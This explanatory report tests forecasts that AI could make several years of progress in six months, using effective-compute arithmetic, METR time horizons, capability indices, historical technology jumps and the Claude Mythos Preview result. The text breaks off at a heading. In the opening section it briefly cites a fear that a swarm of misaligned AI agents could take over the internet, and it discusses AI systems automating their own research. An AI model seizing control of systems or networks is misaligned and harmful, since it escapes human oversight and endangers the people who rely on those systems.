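# Could AI make several years of progress within six months? Testing the claim against the limits of scaling

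## What the claim says and the background needed to judge it

Some forecasters predict that AI will soon advance as far in a few months as it did in the preceding several years. Most of them base this on a feedback loop in AI research. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If these systems take over enough of the research, better models should arrive sooner and speed up the research again. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement and its onset "takeoff".

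The six-month version of the claim is demanding because building a large data centre or bringing a new chip into mass production takes longer than that. The progress would have to come largely from hardware that companies already own or have on order, and from better ways of using it.

### The claims and their wording

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the paper *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI could take over the work of AI researchers, "compressing a decade of algorithmic progress (5+ OOMs) into 1 year". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. This would begin only once hundreds of millions of copies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, are available to do the research. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024),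 called the paper a useful synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley but warned that it relies heavily on speculation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was even more conditional in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that if AI allows "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. The sentence leaves open whether AI will allow this, and a year and a month differ by a factor of twelve. The essay also describes progress as "one smooth curve", so Fortune (2025) placed Altman among those who expect a fairly slow takeoff.

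The most explicit numbers come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company's models gradually take over its research, and from a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which estimates how long each step would take. The forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer. It estimates that people working without AI would then need about four years to build an AI that surpasses the best human researchers, unless the first superhuman coder already had the other skills required, which it gives a 15 per cent chance. With AI doing much of the work, it expects this step to take about 0.3 years. For the next step, to an AI vastly better than any human researcher, it estimates that people alone would need 19 years,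 yet its median dates for the start and end of the step are only four months apart.

That is a claim of many years of progress in less than six months, and its authors are open about how uncertain it is. Their 80 per cent interval for the 19-year figure runs from 2.3 to 380 years. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half, and in a note added that December they conceded that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

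*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the probability of a similar event. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that, after AI has fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

Company leaders in 2026 have mostly described an acceleration already under way. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that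 "everything is happening faster". He had written in an earlier essay, quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, that AI was perhaps "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor autonomously. In December, Altman told an Amazon conference that the rate of change had been astonishing (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). He also expects OpenAI's next class of models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

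None of these remarks puts a number on the speed or goes as far as several years of progress in six months. The research group Epoch AI did find strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). But expectations of a sudden jump have failed before, as Greenblatt (2025) recorded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

These forecasts also use "year" in different senses, so they need a common measure before anyone can test them. Aschenbrenner counts years of algorithmic progress, which leaves out the growth of computing power. Altman counts years of research, an input that may not produce progress in proportion. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the years that human researchers would need with a fixed stock of hardware, a slower pace than the industry has ever worked at. The Forethought researchers count total progress at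 recent rates, from hardware and software together, which is closest to what most listeners would take "several years of progress" to mean.

### Capability, availability and economic effect

A leap in AI can mean a change in what the best model can do, in what the public can use, or in the economy. These changes often happen at different times.

For example, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The capability existed, but customers could not buy it. The company in *AI 2027* likewise keeps one of its strongest models for its own research. When a company releases such a model, users may see a year's improvement in a day, although the best model in existence has barely changed.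 A cheaper version of a model can also make an old capability available to many more people.

Availability also depends on hardware. Running a model for millions of users takes many chips with enough fast memory to hold it. When Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were the largest flagship models, Nesov estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that Nvidia's systems would lag in serving models with tens of trillions of parameters until 2028 or 2029. That is one forum writer's estimate, but the general shortage is better documented. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

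Economic effects usually come later still. A commentary that Willison (2024) posted on a link blog attributes part of the delay to reliability, because a food delivery app that works 80 per cent of the time is of little use, even if it is impressive when it works. Investment is an exception, since it rises before capability does. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. That figure measures how much companies are building, so it is weak evidence of what their models can do.

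The rest of this report is about capability, meaning what the best model can do, whether or not its developer has released it. In June 2026, Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from hardly being able to produce one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Four years of progress in six months would mean another change of that size by the middle of 2027.

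### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training means adjusting the parameters until the outputs are good.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. *AI 2027* gives the example of a network that early on has little more than reflexes, such as following "Pleased to meet" with "you". After roughly an internet's worth of text, it has absorbed an enormous amount of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction. Developers track progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text they held back from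 training, so a lower loss is better.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how its results score. This is easiest when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. It is harder for work such as choosing a promising research question, where it may take months to score the result reliably. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei called it "a red herring" to treat reinforcement learning as different from pretraining when asking why companies scale it up. Whether extra computation improves models equally in both is a separate question.

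A trained model needs computation every time it works on a task. Developers call this inference-time compute, and they can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, running repeated attempts and keeping the best, or setting many agents to work together. The extra computation can also help train new models. *AI 2027* describes a method in which developers use a lot of computation to get better answers out of a model, train a new model to reach those answers with less of it, and repeat.

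The standard network design is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving most weight to the relevant ones, and a further step processes each list separately. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. During training the whole text already exists, so the network can make its predictions for all positions in a passage at once. This suits chips that perform many operations in parallel, and it is much of the reason the design scaled so well. Writing new text is slower because the network has to produce tokens one at a time. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the tokens written so far, a bottleneck that some proposed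 architectures try to remove.

All of this work comes down to additions and multiplications, and a FLOP is one such arithmetic operation. Counting operations makes it possible to compare training runs from different years, even though chips and prices have changed in between. A common rule of thumb for pretraining a transformer is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *AI 2027* gives the same figure for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 67 times as much.

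### Effective compute

Raw FLOP counts miss part of the progress because researchers also find ways to get more out of each operation. A new method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. A method that reaches a given loss with a third of the compute has a multiplier of 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with this method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is how much the older method would need to match it.

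Aschenbrenner put both trends at about half an order of magnitude a year in 2024. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, and the two factors multiply to give tenfold growth in effective compute each year. On those figures a decade of algorithmic progress, at five orders of magnitude, equals about five years of total progress. The headline number shrinks by half once the missing hardware growth comes into the comparison. (Aschenbrenner counts separately the gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools.)

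Some new methods do things the old ones could not do at any practical scale, and for these a multiplier has no clear meaning. The measure works best for steady improvements to a known way of training, and least well for the breakthroughs people often have in mind when they predict a leap.

### What limits scaling

Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computation. It has worked for years, but several things limit it.

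One limit is falling returns. As the loss falls, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor. Research has falling returns too, which *AI 2027* illustrates with a thought experiment. Suppose that the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has halved every year, and that automation then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before the work reached the limits that human researchers would have met years later. Training would become 32 to 1,024 times cheaper within weeks, and then progress would plateau. Falling returns of this sort limit the size of a leap but would not by themselves prevent a fast one.

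Data is another constraint. The supply of human-written text is limited, and pretraining already uses a large part of what is online. Developers can add synthetic data generated by models or pay experts to record how they solve problems, but someone has to check that the model learns from these additions.

Expanding the supply of chips and electricity takes longer than improving software. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes substantial time to reach production at scale. Part of the past growth in hardware performance also came from steps that nobody can repeat indefinitely. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* lists the change from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and the change from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers. It also predicts that spending will slow once AI takes up a large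 enough share of the economy.

Training a large model also occupies chips for a long stretch, and the finished model then needs further training and testing. Companies may choose to wait, too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, almost a quarter of a 26-week window, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, which would lengthen each cycle of self-improvement.

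### Where a leap could come from

The first possible source of a leap to test is more computing power, because the stock of chips limits most of the others. Next come larger pretraining runs, the oldest way of turning that power into capability, and reinforcement learning, a newer way. Using more computation per task can then raise performance without any new training, but it makes each answer more expensive. Finally, a new architecture could in principle change how much capability a given amount of computation produces.

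AI that speeds up AI research comes last because it would act through the other sources, by finding better methods and wasting fewer experiments. The boldest forecasts depend on this source. Kahn reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, with a plausible range from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. In *Takeoff Forecast*, even an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster speeds up algorithmic progress only fivefold, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

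## Turning the claim into a required rate of progress

Before asking whether any of these sources could produce the leap, it helps to work out how large the leap would be. That takes a yardstick for progress and a baseline period to compare the next six months with. The rate of progress that the claim requires, divided by the rate in the baseline period, is the acceleration factor. If progress was steady during the baseline period, the calculation is short:

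acceleration factor = years of progress claimed ÷ length of the window in years.

To make three years of progress in half a year, AI would have to improve six times as fast as it did in the baseline period (3 ÷ 0.5 = 6). "Several years" could also mean two years or five, which give factors of 4 and 10.

The baseline matters as much as the number of years, because AI has not advanced at a constant speed. Someone who has the years before 2024 in mind and someone who has followed the field only since 2025 can both speak of "three years of progress" and mean very different amounts. The yardstick matters too. Time horizons, capability indices and effective compute each give the claim a different size, and each has its own weaknesses. (Loss is a fourth option, best suited to pretraining.)

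### Time horizons

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI can complete, counting the task's length in the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

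ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α/β. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon. With a β of 0.6, for instance, the 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon.

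A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

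METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, and reports that the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

On the older trend, three years of progress is 36 ÷ 7, or about 5.1 doublings, which makes the horizon 35 times as long. To fit that into six months, the horizon would have to double every 1.2 months, which is six times the old pace but only about three times the pace METR now measures. On the newer trend, three years is ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase, and the horizon would have to double every 18 days. Starting from 27 hours, three years of progress at the older rate would bring the horizon to about 950 hours, roughly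 half a working year. At the newer rate, it would reach almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 working years.

By this measure, the more modest claim that AI makes almost a year's progress in six months is already true. Six months at the current pace brings about 1.7 doublings, which took almost a year on the older trend.

It is less clear whether the fast period is the right baseline for the future. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the seven-month pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no sign of this slowdown so far.

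### How precise the horizons are

Few tasks are long enough to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, these were too few to measure the limit of the best model's ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

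The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, more than twice what AI gains in six months at the current pace. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which some observers took for a sudden jump, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but a 35-fold increase would soon exceed their range as well.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get a valid measurement for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is because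 an error that lengthens all the horizons by the same factor does not change the time between doublings. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler names one that outsiders cannot rule out: METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

The trend over a year or two is a fairly solid basis for estimating an acceleration factor, but a single model's horizon is weak evidence of a leap.

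Some doublings in task length may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed that range long ago, so it does little to explain the recent trend. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily for much longer tasks. If it levels off again, a small improvement could let a model gain several doublings.

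Cotra gives a reason to expect something like this. Few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. People routinely divide most large software projects into pieces that take a few weeks each. If all large projects could be divided this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its measured horizon might rise sharply with little change in its ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. The leap from 27 hours to 950 would fall in the range where this effect could appear.

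### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human times altogether. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and weighs them with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is roughly

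score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, so all the capabilities and difficulties can be estimated together. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, which keeps the index useful after individual benchmarks become too easy.

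Epoch AI's capabilities index has an arbitrary zero point and unit size. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. The two models were released about 14 months apart, so the gain between them was about 17 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line over time, so a claim of several years of progress is easy to convert into points.

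Epoch AI intends the ECI scale to be linear, so that a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. This is a modelling choice, as it is with IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130. The agreement between ECI and time horizons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score and that developers work hard to improve on.

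Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. The third-party notes *Epoch AI* describe it as a copy of Epoch's method applied to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The data overlaps little with public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores, and outsiders cannot recalculate the AECI scores. If the AECI ordinarily rises by 15.5 points a year, which is close to the rough ECI figure above, three years of progress would be 46.5 points, compared with 7.75 points in an ordinary six months.

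### Effective compute

Effective compute is the most useful measure for asking where a leap could come from, because it puts hardware and better methods in the same unit. The calculations that follow use reasonable round figures of fourfold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly gain from better methods, which together multiply effective compute by 12 each year. That is slightly generous, because *METR Time Horizons* estimates that compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year and effective compute about tenfold, as Aschenbrenner did.

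At twelvefold yearly growth, three years of progress is 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728-fold growth. Six months would normally bring growth of only the square root of 12, or about 3.5-fold, so the remaining factor of about 500 has to come from something else. At tenfold yearly growth, the remaining factor would be about 320, which is no easier to achieve in practice.

The same arithmetic converts any one-off gain into time:

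years of progress = ln(gain in effective compute) ÷ ln 12.

A new method with a compute multiplier of 3 is worth about five months of ordinary progress, a multiplier of 10 is worth 11 months, and a multiplier of 100 is worth 22 months. By this formula, a company that announces a tenfold gain in efficiency has made just under a year of progress, not the ten years that people often assume.

The table applies the three yardsticks to claims of different sizes. The last column shows how much effective compute would have to grow beyond its usual growth in six months.

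| Progress claimed for six months | Acceleration factor | Doubling time needed, from a 7-month baseline | Doubling time needed, from a 3.6-month baseline | AECI gain at 15.5 points a year | Extra effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3.5 months | 1.8 months | 15.5 points | 3.5-fold |
| 2 years | 4 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months | 31 points | 42-fold |
| 3 years | 6 | 1.2 months | 0.6 months | 46.5 points | 500-fold |
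| 5 years | 10 | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 77.5 points | 72,000-fold |

If the supply of chips cannot accelerate, research has to speed up by more than a factor of 6. Training compute growing at its usual rate doubles in six months, so better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 864. Methods ordinarily improve threefold a year, so this amounts to more than six years of improvement. Research would have to go about 12 times as fast as usual for total progress to go six times as fast.

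### Small gains that look like leaps

A sudden rise in a score may come from a modest improvement. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that one mistake ruins the result, and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the task 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the reliability of each step by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9 per cent, raises the completion rate to 90 per cent.

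The first model has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and the second has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. If every step takes a person equally long, the time horizon has grown tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress at the current pace. A user who saw only the success rate on the 100-step task might well guess that the improvement was larger. The calculation illustrates the effect but is not a forecast, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

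Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a little extra capability raises a benchmark score a lot where the benchmark's curve is steep. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.3 per point, a model at 145 would score 18 per cent and a model at 155 would score 82 per cent. At 15.5 points a year, ordinary progress would cover those ten points in less than eight months.

Researchers argued about this effect a few years ago under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. If an answer has five digits and only a fully correct answer counts,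 raising the accuracy of each digit from 60 to 90 per cent lifts the score from 8 to 59 per cent. With partial credit, the improvement in GPT-3 models' arithmetic looked smooth.

Both sides were partly right. Someone who needs the correct sum gains a new ability when the model starts getting the whole answer right. But the jump is poor evidence that underlying progress has sped up, which is what an acceleration factor measures.

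### Benchmarks and work inside companies

A model's horizon may also be far longer on a benchmark than in everyday use. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the two using data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside the companies. Naam converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80 per cent success, which were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

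A factor of 33 is about five doublings, almost exactly the size of a three-year leap on METR's older trend, so changing the kind of task can move the horizon as far as the claimed leap would. A large gap would not surprise METR, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, its human times come from people new to the material, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

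A constant gap, like a constant error in the human times, would leave the acceleration factor unchanged. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If so, AI is improving more slowly at real research work than on benchmarks, and a leap on a benchmark would overstate how much more AI can do for a company. However, this evidence covers only four months at one company.

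Naam lists three objections: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The first has some merit, because Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from an index and some exceed the 16 hours that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably. The second is hard to settle because Anthropic has published less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

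Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap at 80 per cent success. If 15 per cent of the tasks were impossible as set, a model would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80 per cent horizon. A fixed share of impossible tasks would not by itself make the gap grow, but the gap could grow if employees give harder and vaguer work to better models. The internal horizon would then understate the improvement.

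For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" for models a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet calculate a baseline rate, let alone an acceleration factor, for the part of research that depends most on judgement.

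## Checking whether such leaps have happened before

The more common sudden leaps are in technology, the less evidence is needed to support a claim that AI could make three years of progress in six months. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common such leaps are, and AI's record since 2022 is more directly relevant.

### Jumps in other technologies

The broadest search for sudden leaps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly and completed 21 case studies, from ship sizes to chess programs. In each case the researchers gathered historical data on something measurable, such as the longest bridge span in the world, which gave them 38 trends in total.

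One way to measure a jump is by how many years early it came. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 200 units higher, which represents 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers counted only jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. Many came from sparse or erratic data, which makes the old trend hard to extrapolate. Ten events caused large jumps that were clear breaks with the past, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That share is probably higher than it would be in a random sample, because the researchers picked technologies that looked likely to have jumped.

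*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. In some of them, steady improvement in one feature of a technology had no effect on the record until another feature crossed a threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one had the range to make it. When Alcock and Brown flew across non-stop in 1919, the record rose all at once to reflect sixteen years of improvement, and their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, because a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to get that far.

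Two other jumps came from new physics. Chemical explosives became about four times as powerful over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were then as powerful as about 4,500 times their weight in TNT. In 1987 physicists found a material that lost its electrical resistance at over 90 kelvin, although the accepted theory had seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

Some record-breakers were extreme in one respect and poor in others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years' progress for a short message, but a text of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Many AI benchmarks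 are just as narrow, so a jump on one of them is less surprising and less informative than a jump in an index that combines many benchmarks.

The study is of limited help with a six-month claim because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress. By its method, three years of progress in half a year is a jump of 2.5 years. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data in each trend, but the study gives no such figure for jumps of two or three years.

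Neither of its two AI trends contained a ten-year jump, but they suggest that smaller jumps do happen. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in recognising images in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend, and the best chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of its trend. Two cases are too few to show how often such jumps happen, and each concerns a single skill. Grace's intuition is that jumps in narrow measures should average out in broader ones, but she was not sure.

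Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, people should expect faster progress after a sudden jump.

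### The acceleration since 2024

AI progress has already had one well-documented change of pace. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for it in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 per cent time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means constant progress. Two others allowed a break, one at whatever date fitted best and the other between ordinary models and reasoning models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The remaining five curves bend upwards by different amounts. The most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

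A flexible curve will fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. Using expanding-window cross-validation, the researchers fitted each curve to the earliest few results, compared its predictions with what came later, then added one more result and repeated the process. Their main score was the average error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases had not merely made progress look faster.

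On the first three measures, two separate lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and progress may still be speeding up.

If two lines are the right description, six months now bring as much progress as 12 to 18 months did on the older trend. To fit three years of progress into six months, AI progress would have to speed up by another 2 to 3 times if those years are measured at the older pace, or by 6 times if they are measured at the recent pace.

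The cause of the change is hard to isolate because, within a few months, developers started using more computation per task, relying more on reinforcement learning and having their models reason in text.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

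The three measures that did accelerate depend mainly on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and a computer can check the answers. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, so the factor of 2 to 3 may not apply to everything AI does.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most striking jump since then came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's earlier models had advanced along a nearly straight line on the company's own index, the AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, takes its scores from Anthropic's chart. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, had about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point gain took two months, whereas at 15.5 points a year it would have taken just over six.

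The higher figure in the post's title comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and Anthropic's tests of it. Anthropic split the trend in scores at a chosen model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The company tried three breakpoints, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. The blog post gives the slopes for the two ends of that range.

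| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio | Six months at the later slope, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2.1 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers two months and depends on a single new model. Moving the break to Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, spreads the same jump over nearly five months and makes it look much gentler. The steeper ratio, held for two months, gives 8.6 months of progress, which is more than the scores themselves suggest. According to the post, its reading of the chart may be off.

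Even the steeper slope would not produce three years of progress in six months. It would add 33.7 points, or about 2.1 years of progress at the old rate. Three years of progress would require a slope of 94 points a year. Three consecutive eight-point jumps, two months apart, would add only a year and a half of progress.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. Anthropic later put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 156.2 to 162.8, which spans about five months of ordinary progress. Most benchmarks in the index were too easy to place the model precisely, and Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. Because the period is so short, the estimated rate also depends heavily on the dates used. The writer Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if a full release would have needed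 another month, the eight-point gain took three months. That is about twice the old rate rather than three times.

Todd also proposed a test. If Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two, its time horizon at 80 per cent success should be around six hours. According to an update to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version, compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is about 1.4 doublings in two months, which is very fast, but the horizon was only about half what Todd had expected. The version Anthropic announced may have been somewhat better.

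### Explanations for the jump

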